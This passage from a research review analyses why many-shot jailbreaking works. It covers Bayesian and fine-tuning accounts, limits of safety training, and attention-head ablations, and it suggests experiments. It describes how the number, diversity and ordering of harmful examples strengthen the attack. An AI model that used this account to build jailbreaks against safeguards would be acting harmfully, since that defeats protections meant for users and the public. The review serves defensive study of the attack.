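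That conclusion depends on taking the fitted constants literally. This reading could be checked in the synthetic experiments, where the five sources were equally common and the fitted priors for the original models came out roughly equal, but there is no such check for Llama. The quality of the fit does not show whether the literal reading is right either. Across seven instruction-trained models, from one billion to 405 billion parameters, the average relative error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

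Extrapolation provides better evidence for the Bayesian law. When Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to the first 5% of every synthetic curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law's error was 0.049 and the power law's was 0.062. But a version of the Bayesian law with more free constants had an error of 0.182, the highest of any formula, so the advantage depends on how they simplified the law. They say they have not proven that language models are Bayesian learners.

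### When later examples count for less

The Bayesian law conflicts with the measured power law over how quickly NLL reaches its floor. With a fixed efficiency, every example adds the same amount to the log odds. Once compliance is the more probable behaviour, the probability of the refusing behaviour shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so NLL reaches its floor much sooner than it would under a power law.

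Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, remove the conflict by making evidence accumulate more slowly as the prompt grows:

log odds after n examples = b + g·nˢ

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, g is the strength of the evidence, and s is a number below 1. The probability of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve and passes 50% when n = (−b/g)^(1/s).

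If Bigelow and colleagues are right, safety training that lowers the prior gives more protection than the law with fixed efficiency implies, though enough shots would still produce the jailbreak. For example, with a prior of 0.001 (b of about −6.9) and invented values of g = 1.25 and s = 0.5, their curve passes 50% at about 30 shots. Making the prior 100 times smaller moves that point to about 85 shots, compared with 51 under the law with fixed efficiency.

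They tested their formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five sets of yes-or-no personality questions, including the psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism sets used in research on many-shot jailbreaking. They varied both the number of shots and the strength of activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state to push it towards a behaviour. In their formula, steering adds a constant to the log odds, exactly as a change of prior would. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossing points.

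These impressive figures test some parts of the theory better than others. Bigelow and colleagues predicted results for steering strengths left out of the fit, but not for prompts longer than those they had fitted. They fitted averages over many prompts, and in at least one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. They also introduced the exponent s to match power laws that others had measured, rather than deriving it from Bayes' theorem. A strict Bayesian learner would discount later examples only to the extent that they repeated what earlier ones had shown.

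### A theoretical limit on safety training

A year before the work on many-shot jailbreaking, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had used similar reasoning to prove a general result. They write a model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

P = w·P_bad + (1 − w)·P_good

P_bad is an ill-behaved component and w is its weight before the model sees a prompt. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. Their main theorem has three conditions:

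- The weight w is above zero, however small.
- P_bad has a negative average score.
- In text drawn from P_bad, each new sentence is on average more probable under P_bad than under P_good, by more than a fixed amount d in log probability, however long the text already is.

Under these conditions, some prompt brings the model's average score arbitrarily close to that of P_bad. As in the two-behaviour example, this is because the log odds of the ill-behaved component start low but gain at least d per sentence on average, so enough text of the right kind overcomes any starting point. With w = 0.001 and d = 0.5, the odds would be about even after 14 sentences. By also assuming a limit on how widely the evidence can vary between texts, Wolf and colleagues extend the result to models protected by a fixed safety prompt and to conversations in which each user turn is short.

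The conclusion depends mostly on the third condition, that the better-behaved and worse-behaved parts of the distribution stay distinguishable by a fixed amount indefinitely. Being able to split a distribution into two such parts does not guarantee this. If evidence accumulates as Bigelow and colleagues propose, the gain per sentence falls towards zero and the condition fails. The total evidence would still grow without limit, so the conclusion would hold in a weaker form, with the attack needing more text. If the total levelled off, the conclusion would fail. The required prompt could also be too long for the model's context window.

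The theorem applies to any text typical of the ill-behaved component, so the context does not have to consist of questions and answers. Wolf and colleagues report preliminary signs that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of safety training, makes undesired behaviour easier to distinguish from desired behaviour. If so, this training raises d as well as lowering w, which makes each harmful example stronger evidence.

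### A prompt rewritten as a change of weights

The third approach treats examples as a substitute for training. Chen and colleagues argue that processing harmful examples has the effect of fine-tuning a model on them, although the stored weights never change. They build on a mathematical identity from *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025).

In a transformer, attention passes its output to a small network whose first operation is multiplication by a weight matrix W. Let A(x) be the attention output for a query x alone, and A(C, x) the output when a context C comes before it. Dherin and colleagues ask what change to W would let the network, without the context, compute exactly what it computes with the context. The smallest such change is:

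ΔW = W · (A(C, x) − A(x)) · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W · (A(C, x) − A(x)), which is the difference the context made. For example, if W leaves every vector unchanged, A(x) is (1, 0) and A(C, x) is (1, 1), then ΔW adds a copy of the first coordinate to the second, so the modified network turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) without any context.

The identity is exact, and Dherin and colleagues extend it to stacks of layers. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression (fitting straight-line relationships), replacing the context with the modified weights changed the outputs by about one part in a million. But the modified weights only describe the computation, and the hardware never calculates them. Each query x also needs its own ΔW, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every query. Dherin and colleagues point out this difference and show that a single fixed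 change can approximate the context's effect over many queries, again for linear regression.

They also describe how ΔW changes as the context grows token by token, and they write each step as gradient descent, the procedure that ordinary training uses to reduce a loss. They explain in a remark that this is a matter of algebra, since any sequence of changes to a matrix can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss. The result holds for every prompt, including one with no examples, and for an untrained network with random weights.

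A prompt works like training in a more meaningful sense only if the loss being reduced is the error on the task. Dherin and colleagues show this exactly only for a simplified form of attention with specially chosen weights, where reading a list of number pairs is equivalent to one step of gradient descent on the squared prediction error. For a trained transformer with ordinary attention, they found that the implicit changes and real fine-tuning reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. All these experiments used linear regression, so they don't show whether a language model treats harmful dialogues the same way.

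### Does many-shot jailbreaking amount to fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that the effect of the examples "can be viewed as" similar to fine-tuning under a first-order approximation. In the theoretical part, they go further, claiming to prove an equivalence and calling the model's state during the attack "structurally isomorphic" to that of a model fine-tuned on the same examples. Their derivation does not support this stronger claim, and it has gaps even as an argument for the weaker one.

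Chen and colleagues assume that reading the examples changes the model's internal representation of a harmful request in the same way as a gradient step on the harmful answers. This assumption is the most important gap in their derivation. They then approximate the effect of such a step, which shows how a small amount of fine-tuning would shift the representation, but not that reading the examples causes the same shift. The identity from Dherin and colleagues cannot justify the assumption, since its gradient need not be related to the probability of harmful answers.

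The number of examples causes another problem. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on harmful example i. Chen and colleagues use a sum for real fine-tuning and an average for the effect of the prompt:

fine-tuning: new weights = old weights − step size × (g₁ + … + gₙ)

prompt: new weights = old weights − step size × (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n

Suppose that each example alone would move the representation by 0.1 in the direction of compliance. Summing these effects would move it by 1.6 after 16 examples and by 12.8 after 128, while averaging them would move it by 0.1 in both cases. More examples make the average less noisy, as in the toy model, but don't change the expected shift. The formula alone therefore doesn't predict the central fact about many-shot jailbreaking, that it gets stronger with more shots, or explain the growing drift in activations that Chen and colleagues measured.

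Letting the step size increase with the number of examples, n, would restore the growth, but this would be a new assumption with no derivation behind it. It would also make the first-order approximation less reliable. That approximation keeps effects proportional to the step size and discards those proportional to its square, so it is accurate only for small steps. If the total step grows in proportion to n, the discarded terms grow as n², and the approximation would be least reliable at hundreds of shots, where the jailbreak works best.

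The comparison with fine-tuning may still be correct. Examples in a prompt may well move a model in roughly the direction that training on them would, and a defence based on this idea could work even if the derivation fails. For now, the comparison is a hypothesis about the direction of the effect and does not explain how the effect grows with the number of examples.

If it held, it would strongly support the few-shot sense of in-context learning, with the question-answer pairs acting as training data. But the underlying identity applies to any text, and to any layer that combines an input with its context, so it describes the falling loss over a news report equally well. It is also compatible with function vectors. In standard transformers, the implicit change includes both a change to W and an added vector, which Dherin and colleagues compare to the vectors Todd and colleagues found.

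### Where the predictions differ

The order of the shots may help distinguish the models. The toy model takes an average and the Bayesian law takes a product, so neither result depends on order. Fine-tuning one example at a time does depend on order, because each gradient is calculated with the weights left by the previous example. However, the two formulas that Chen and colleagues use calculate every gradient at the original weights, so they also predict no order effect. A clear order effect would count against the simplest version of all three models. Step-by-step fine-tuning would explain it, but an averaging head that gives more weight to recent shots would explain it equally well.

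The defence that Chen and colleagues propose adds exactly one refusal at the end of the prompt. The Bayesian model and the toy model both predict that a single refusal after 100 compliant answers should change little. In the Bayesian example with P₊ = 0.9 and P₋ = 0.01, one refusal cancels about half of the evidence from one compliant example, wherever it appears. In the toy model, it is one vector among many. The Bayesian prediction changes if the complying behaviour almost never includes a refusal, because one refusal is then very strong evidence against that behaviour.

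The models differ more clearly in their predictions about diverse examples, at least when the final request is on a new topic. Suppose a language model has a prior of 1 in 1,000 for complying on every topic and 1 in 100 for complying only on topic A. Examples from topic A fit both behaviours equally well, so the odds between the two stay at 1 to 10 however many examples there are, and the chance of compliance on topic B can never rise much above 9%. Examples from several topics remove this limit because they rule out the narrow behaviour. This argument extends the law of Arora and colleagues, which treats all examples as identical and so cannot account for diversity.

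The fine-tuning account predicts no such ceiling. Narrow examples should affect a request on another topic to the extent that their gradients overlap with the request's, and if gradients add up, the effect should keep growing with more examples. In the toy model, diversity has two opposing effects. It makes the vectors more variable, which slows the approach to the limit, and it changes the average vector, perhaps to one that represents a more general task. Testing whether the effect of narrow examples on an unrelated topic levels off as their number grows would be more informative than comparing narrow and diverse examples at a single length.

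The models also make different predictions about behaviours that are initially unlikely. In the Bayesian account, a behaviour with a lower prior needs more examples, but each example contributes as much evidence as before. In fine-tuning, surprising examples have more influence. With the usual loss, the push at the model's output is proportional to one minus the probability of the answer shown, so an answer with a probability of 1% pushes almost ten times as hard as one with a probability of 90%. Safety training that made harmful answers less likely would then also make each harmful example move the model further, which would partly offset the protection. The toy model has no prior, and any effect of safety training would have to come through the later layers.

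In the Bayesian account, a behaviour with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the prompt contains, whereas fine-tuning can teach a new behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues came close to testing this difference with a task in which the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had swapped meanings, so the model had to learn an unfamiliar mapping from the examples. Their formula fitted about as well as it did for the personality questions, which could be because pretraining had already given the model a small expectation of swapped labels. It is equally possible that an S-shaped curve fits new learning as well as it fits selection, in which case the good fit for harmful personalities is weaker evidence that examples merely select them.

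## Experiments and measurements inside the model

Several mechanisms explain the curves of success against the number of examples equally well. A more direct test is to interfere with a model's attention heads and see what the model can no longer do. Researchers have done this mostly with harmless tasks, so the results apply to many-shot jailbreaking only if the jailbreak relies on the same heads. Much of the evidence from harmful prompts comes from measuring the model without interfering with it, and these measurements are harder to interpret.

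### Disabling both kinds of head

The case for induction heads began with Olsson and colleagues, who wanted to show that these heads drive in-context learning in general, in large models as well as small ones. In models with one to three layers, induction heads appeared during training at the same time as the token-loss difference improved, and removing the heads made that difference worse. Olsson and colleagues described repeating arbitrary sequences as a simple form of few-shot learning, but their ablations measured loss on text rather than accuracy on few-shot tasks.

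Yin and Steinhardt measured both. They compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to seven billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2 and one Llama 2. All 12 are base models, which have had no safety training. Each attention head received two scores:

- **Induction score.** The model reads 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. At each token in the second half, the score counts how much attention the head pays to the token that came next in the first half. Yin and Steinhardt averaged this over 1,000 random sequences.
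- **Function vector score.** This is how far the head raises the probability of the right answer in Todd and colleagues' substitution test, here with ten examples per prompt.

They computed function vector scores on 26 tasks and tested few-shot accuracy on 19 others, so that no task was used both to choose heads and to test them.

Induction heads and function vector heads were mostly distinct. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by each score, which is about 20 heads in Pythia 6.9B. In seven of the 12 models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five they shared 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score.

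This correlation makes a simple ablation misleading, because disabling the best induction heads also disables some heads that help represent the task. Yin and Steinhardt first ran this simple ablation, disabling between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by fixing each one's output at its average. Disabling induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than disabling random heads, but less than disabling function vector heads. The gap between induction and function vector heads shrank as they disabled more heads, probably because the two sets increasingly overlapped.

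They then repeated the experiment, but spared any head in the top 2% by function vector score when disabling induction heads, and any head in the top 2% by induction score when disabling function vector heads. In models with more than one billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling the remaining function vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

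In models with more than 345 million parameters, token-loss difference instead depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads, although the margin shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither kind of head mattered much more than random heads. The largest model tested had seven billion parameters, so it is unclear whether any margin would remain in today's much larger systems.

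Two features of the design favour function vector heads in the few-shot comparison. First, the function vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score only measures where a head attends in random text. Heads chosen for improving few-shot answers are more likely to matter for few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. Second, the exclusions leave heads that score highly on both measures intact in both experiments. Yin and Steinhardt attribute these heads' influence to their function vector role, but disabling a whole head cannot show which of its functions was responsible. If the copying used in few-shot learning happens mainly in these shared heads, the exclusions would hide its effect.

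### What token-loss difference leaves out

Token-loss difference compares the loss at two positions, so any harm to prediction that is equal at both cancels out. The result for this measure therefore doesn't show that function vector heads contribute little to predicting ordinary text.

In the made-up figures below, two ablations do the same harm at token 500 but affect the token-loss difference differently.

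| Condition | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Ablation adds 0.3 at both positions | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Ablation adds 0.1 early and 0.3 late | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The paper compares a standard model with a "grown" model, which gains layers during training, and a "looped" model, which passes text through some of its layers more than once. Early in the text, after the first few tokens, disabling function vector heads harmed predictions more than disabling induction heads did. That harm then largely levelled off, while the harm from disabling induction heads kept growing with position. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than function vector heads for later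 tokens, but disabling function vector heads still hurt few-shot performance more in all three models.

Many-shot prompts contain tens of thousands of tokens, so a contribution that grows with position could matter more there than in the ten-shot prompts that Yin and Steinhardt used. But position in ordinary text is not the same as the number of examples in a prompt, so testing this would require ablations on prompts with hundreds of examples.

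Function vector heads may differ in what they do. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides them into "writers" and "cancellers", based on two rule-following tasks in three Pythia models. If some heads work against the answer that others promote, disabling them all together measures only the net effect.

### Function vector heads that began as induction heads

The two scores may be correlated because of how the heads develop during training. Yin and Steinhardt also examined seven Pythia models at eight points during training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end. Many of the strongest function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. They found no heads that changed in the other direction.

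Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for why induction scores fall in some function vector heads during training. Induction may be a stepping stone, a simple mechanism that a model learns early and replaces in some heads with a more effective one. Alternatively, function vector heads may combine induction with something else, so their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the stepping-stone explanation because function vector heads with low induction scores still matter a great deal for few-shot accuracy. However, it doesn't account for the function vector heads that never had high induction scores. They suggest testing it by removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still form.

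The timing also limits how far the main result generalises. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before strong function vector heads did. A partly trained model therefore seems able to learn from examples to some extent without strong function vector heads. Disabling heads in a finished model shows what that model depends on, but a model with different training or architecture could depend on something else.

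### Few-shot tasks that do depend on copying

An earlier set of ablations seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They identified induction heads much as Yin and Steinhardt did, by measuring attention in repeated random sequences, then disabled the top 1% or 3%. For comparison, they disabled the same number of random heads in the same layers.

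Several of the tasks used abstract patterns with meaningless labels. In the repetition task, "Foo" labels letter sequences like X H X H and "Bar" labels random letters. In the word-pair tasks, "Foo" might label a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The query's word pair never appeared among the examples, so the model could not copy the answer from one of them.

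The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples; guessing would score about 50%. In the column for blocked attention, the heads stayed active but could not attend to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt.

| Task | Intact model | 3% of heads disabled, chosen by induction score | Induction attention blocked in the same heads | 3% of heads disabled at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
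| Repetition | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Recursion (such as V D D D) | 91.5% | 52.9% | 58.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding (such as V G M G V) | 80.4% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

Disabling about 30 of the model's 1,024 attention heads brought accuracy on the letter tasks close to chance. Blocking only the induction pattern lowered accuracy on those tasks nearly as much, and in InternLM2-20B it usually lowered accuracy more than disabling the heads completely.

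Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy on ordinary language tasks, compared with none. In Llama-3-8B, disabling the 1% of attention heads with the highest induction scores cut this benefit by 63.8% on a test of whether sentences are subjective, while disabling random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment test the benefit fell by 113%, so the damaged model did worse with examples than without. On hate speech detection, however, disabling the high-scoring heads reduced the benefit no more than disabling random ones.

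Yin and Steinhardt argue that in ablations like these, effects attributed to copying really come from heads that also represent the task. Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude such heads, which could explain much of the disagreement. The blocked-attention experiment weakens this objection because it disrupts a particular attention pattern rather than everything a head does. It does not remove the objection entirely, because blocking that pattern also stops the heads from reading earlier labels, which a head that represents the task may need too.

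The choice of tasks could also explain part of the disagreement. A model has seen opposites and translations many times in pretraining, so a few examples are enough to identify the task. But it can learn only from the prompt that a fruit followed by an animal means "Foo". *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives similar evidence from artificial token sequences, which models also had to learn from the prompt. Disabling all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing. A model with three billion parameters stayed above chance, but its performance still fell sharply. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the models.

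If copying matters most for unfamiliar mappings, different kinds of many-shot jailbreak could rely on different mechanisms. In the yes-or-no personality tests, the attacker wants a one-word answer that already appears many times in the prompt, so copying could supply it. Every chat model has learned to answer questions helpfully, and a detailed answer to a new harmful request is not in the prompt, so copying could supply at most the answer's opening words and style.

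### Copying words and copying meanings

Both sets of ablations use random tokens to find induction heads, and this method can only reveal word-for-word copying. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models also copy meanings, largely through different heads.

Feucht and colleagues tested attention heads on words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from a prompt in which the word had appeared earlier and inserted it into a prompt where it had not, at the position just before the word begins. A head that copies one token at a time can make only "w" more likely. If the inserted output also makes "ax" more likely at the next step, the head is probably carrying the whole word. They call heads that do this concept induction heads, and found little overlap between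 them and the best token-copying heads.

They then disabled each group in four models of about seven or eight billion parameters. The models had to read a list of ten words and continue a second list that repeated, translated or otherwise transformed the first. In Llama-2-7b, the results were clear:

- Without concept induction heads, the model did worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy word for word.
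- Without token induction heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still do the tasks that depend on meaning.
- It could copy ordinary English words without either group, presumably because the other one took over.

When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token induction heads in Llama-2-7b and asked the model to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

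Yin and Steinhardt showed that few-shot accuracy survives the loss of heads that copy tokens, provided the best function vector heads remain. But a head that copies only meanings would score low on random sequences, so their ablation of induction heads would mostly have left it in place. The looser, "fuzzy" copying that Olsson and colleagues had in mind may therefore matter more for few-shot tasks than the ablation suggests.

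Concept induction heads and function vector heads are related, but the first seem to supply the meaning to express and the second the task to perform on it. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function vector score, although the correlation across all heads was weak. Feucht and colleagues tested the heads' roles by transplanting their outputs between translation prompts. When they moved the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one, the model translated the Spanish word into Chinese. When they moved the outputs of function vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English. Disabling function vector heads also significantly impaired every task except verbatim copying.

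By analogy, the new request in a many-shot jailbreak would supply the subject of the answer, and the examples would supply the instruction to answer rather than refuse. Function vector heads would then be the more likely route for the examples' harmful influence. But nobody has shown that compliance with harmful requests behaves like a language in this respect.

### Heads that copy false answers

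The experiment closest to an intervention on harmful imitation is in *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied prompts where every example has a wrong answer. It used 14 text-classification datasets and swapped the labels consistently, so that, for instance, every positive film review in a prompt was labelled "negative". Each prompt contained up to 40 examples.

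With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with swapped labels than with correct ones. Labels assigned at random reduced accuracy by 15 points, about half as much. With swapped labels, the model was following the pattern rather than making arbitrary errors. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the wrong label that the swap implied twice as often with 40 examples as with none.

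Halawi and colleagues then looked at where in the network the wrong answers came from. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the vector at an earlier layer to estimate roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. In GPT-J, accuracy with correct and wrong examples was similar through the first 13 layers, then quickly diverged. On all but one dataset, stopping after layer 16 gave better accuracy with wrong examples than running the whole model. The correct answer was often available halfway through the network, and later layers replaced it.

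Attention heads caused most of the accuracy loss in those later layers. Disabling all of them after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy on swapped labels from 37.4% to 47.6%, while disabling the other main component of those layers, the feed-forward networks, raised it only to 38.0%. Disabling the attention heads barely changed accuracy with correct examples, which fell from 65.5% to 64.5%. In GPT-NeoX, a larger model, disabling the late attention heads did not help.

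Halawi and colleagues searched GPT-J for "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the query and promote those labels. For the query "beet", such a head attends to the wrong label after "garlic" or "kale", which is a fuzzy form of induction. They used only an artificial dataset about plants, sports and animals to pick the five heads that did this most strongly, about 1% of the total, and then set those heads' outputs to zero. Across the 14 real datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels and did little harm when the examples were correct. Disabling five random heads had hardly any benefit.

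The effect varied by dataset. When only half the labels were wrong, disabling the five heads closed an average of 15% of the gap across all datasets, but it closed 66% for poem sentiment and slightly widened the gap for hate speech. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the relevant components, or that setting a head's output to zero disrupts the model in other ways. They recommend using the head's average output instead, as later researchers did.

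This experiment counts against the view that imitation of bad examples is too widely distributed in the model to reduce without general damage. But good performance is easy to preserve on a classification task. GPT-J could often classify the text correctly by layer 16 whether or not the examples were correct, so it relied little on the late heads when they were. A fairer test of general damage would use tasks that the model can learn only from the prompt, like those of Crosbie and Shutova.

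The wrong label also always appears in the prompt, where the model can copy it, unlike the answer to a new harmful request. And since Halawi and colleagues chose heads by their attention to labels, some of the five might also represent the task of swapping labels. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a mechanism between copying and task representation. It studies off-by-one addition, where the sums in the examples are one too high. The model first works out the ordinary sum, and "function induction heads" then apply the extra step of adding one, which they pick up from the examples. The paper compares this mechanism with the false induction heads and finds that in both cases the model reaches a normal answer and then modifies it to fit the examples.

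A similar process could occur in a jailbreak, where the model would normally refuse but the examples add a later step that overrides the refusal. This would help explain how a model can keep its ability to refuse and still comply after enough examples. It is only an analogy, though, because neither experiment used harmful requests.

### Activation drift under harmful examples

To measure a model's internal state during many-shot jailbreaking, Chen and colleagues placed between one and 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations (the vector of numbers inside the model) at the final token. They plotted the results using principal component analysis, which reduces long vectors to the few directions in which they vary most. They fitted these directions to harmful and harmless requests presented on their own, so the plot largely separates the two.

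In both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same request moved across this map as the number of examples grew. It was among the harmful requests with one example, moved steadily towards the harmless ones with two, four and eight, and was entirely on the harmless side with 16. Chen and colleagues interpret this drift as an accumulation of small, consistent shifts, one from each example, and treat it as evidence for their comparison with fine-tuning.

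Chen and colleagues do not mention an important control for this experiment, a comparison with harmless examples of the same number and length. Any long conversation might change the activations at the final token, and one full of helpful answers might well move them towards the region for requests that the model normally answers. If 16 questions about cooking moved the harmful request just as far, the drift would not depend on the examples being harmful. A second control could use harmful requests followed by refusals, to show whether the compliant answers matter or only the topic.

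The drift also does not match the success rates closely. Chen and colleagues say that by 16 examples the request has escaped the refusal mechanism. Yet in their tests with 32 to 256 examples, attacks on the same Qwen model succeeded at most about 40% of the time. The success rates cover a whole benchmark, and the map may show requests that were easier than average. Even so, crossing to the harmless side of the map does not seem to be enough to make a model comply.

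The order of the points also does not show that each example adds the same amount. The number of examples doubles at each step, so if every example contributed equally, each movement would be twice as large as the one before. Equal movements would mean that later examples contribute less, as in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. Measuring the distances would distinguish these possibilities and test the fine-tuning account better than the direction of the drift alone.

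### Speaker labels and personality traits

A model also has to infer from the prompt who is speaking. Anil and colleagues examined this because many-shot jailbreaking still works when the usual user and assistant labels are replaced. They computed the average difference between the activations at the two labels across 1,000 conversations. This difference gives a direction in the model's internal space that distinguishes the two speakers. In 100 other conversations, they replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange" and measured how well the activations at the new labels aligned with this direction.

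At first, the activations at the new labels didn't match those at the real labels well, but within a few turns each new label came to resemble the real label for its role. This happened even in conversations that began with the assistant, which is unusual for a chat model. In those conversations, each new label initially resembled the real label for the opposite role, and the model corrected this over later turns. The activations at the real labels changed little throughout.

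The experiment used ordinary conversations from data for training a model of human preferences, and none contained an attack. The result therefore helps to explain how a model handles unfamiliar formatting, but not why it starts to give harmful answers. The labels also took only a few turns to learn, whereas Claude 2.0 needed dozens of examples before it often complied with policy-breaking requests. A model may need to learn the roles before a jailbreak in an unusual format can work, but it learns them too quickly for this to explain the long, gradual rise in compliance.

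Researchers can apply the same approach to personality traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. An automated procedure finds a trait's direction from a plain-language description. After the model processes a prompt, but before it begins to answer, researchers can measure how far its activations lie in that direction and flag a shift in personality.

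Such a measurement would be most informative for behaviours like the insults and the malign personality answers. If harmful examples strengthened a trait but harmless ones of the same length did not, this would support the idea that examples select an existing behaviour, since the direction for the trait comes from outside the prompt. It would not show how the examples strengthened the trait, which could be through induction heads, function vector heads or both.

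### What correlation cannot show

A change inside the model that accompanies compliance could cause it, result from it or share a cause with it. Even a change that does cause compliance may be only part of the explanation. For example, an attack can succeed without erasing all of the model's internal signs that a request is harmful. Some attention heads may still respond to the harm while the attack suppresses others that would normally lead to a refusal. A two-dimensional map like the one in the drift experiment could easily miss the surviving signal.

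In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), researchers identified internal features that were highly active during successful jailbreaks, but disabling the strongest ones did not stop the attacks. One possible explanation they give is that a feature can be very active and still have little influence on the output. Another is that many features may contribute to a jailbreak, so that others compensate when a few are disabled. They also suggest that the map of the model's internal connections they used to choose the features could have been wrong.

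*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) gives a clearer case of a correlation that fails to explain the model's behavior. The paper examines jailbreaks that surround a harmful request with extra text, called a wrapper. Wrappers consistently drew the model's attention, but they did so just as much when the model refused as when it complied, so the shift in attention could not explain why only some of the jailbreaks worked.

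Disabling heads was more informative. Of the several ways the researchers ranked the heads, the best was by how much a wrapper changed the size of a head's output. Completely disabling the top-ranked heads made the model comply less with wrapped harmful requests and mostly left its behaviour on harmless ones intact. Weakening the same heads or adjusting where they attended had small, inconsistent effects. So at least some jailbreaks depend on particular heads, but the researchers did not choose these heads by their induction or function vector scores, and wrappers are a different kind of attack from a long series of examples.

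### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have disabled both induction heads and function vector heads while measuring compliance with harmful many-shot prompts. Existing ablations cover either harmless few-shot tasks or other kinds of jailbreak. The link from Yin and Steinhardt's results to many-shot jailbreaking is therefore an inference, based mainly on their shared format of examples followed by a query.

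The experiment would need a model with open weights and safety training. Researchers would need to score its heads again, since safety training could have changed what they do. They could then disable each kind of head separately, treating heads that score highly on both measures as a third group, and compare the results with disabling random heads from the same layers. They could also include concept induction heads, which copy meanings, because scores based on random tokens tend to miss this kind of copying.

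Disabling heads might damage the model so much that it produces nonsense, which would lower the attack success rate even if those heads had no specific role in the jailbreak. It also tends to raise the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of almost any text, harmful or not. A more useful measure is how quickly NLL falls as examples are added, calculated separately for compliant answers, refusals and answers to harmless questions.

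If disabling function vector heads flattened the curves for both harmful and harmless examples, while disabling induction heads did not, this would be strong evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is few-shot learning in Brown and colleagues' sense. If disabling function vector heads instead raised the NLL of compliant answers by the same proportion at every prompt length, only the intercept would have changed, and the heads would matter for giving compliant answers at all rather than for learning from the examples. A flatter curve for harmful examples alone would suggest a mechanism specific to safety behaviour. No change would be the least informative outcome, because other heads might have taken over, much as Llama-2-7b could still copy English words after losing either of its two groups of copying heads.

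## Experiments that change what the examples say and how they are presented

Researchers can also study the mechanism without examining a model's internals, by changing one property of the examples and keeping the rest fixed. This method works on commercial models whose weights are secret, and researchers have used it on harmful prompts as well as harmless ones.

Each example has surface features, such as its words and layout, and also shows a behaviour. If surface statistics drive a failure, the model should misbehave most when the new request shares many tokens with the examples, and a given passage should have much the same effect however the prompt presents it. If the model learns a task, its answer should follow the behaviour shown, even when the request shares few words with the examples. Suppose a prompt contains questions about gardening, each answered in rhyme, and then a question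 about tax. A model that had learned to answer in rhyme would produce a rhyme about tax, whereas a model that only copies would have few useful tokens to repeat.

### Examples from a different topic

Anil and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Claude 2.0, using final requests from the deception category and examples from other categories. Examples from the discrimination category alone failed to produce the jailbreak, but a mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. They found the same pattern for most of the categories they tested, and the separate group that repeated the attack on HarmBench also found that the diversity of the examples mattered.

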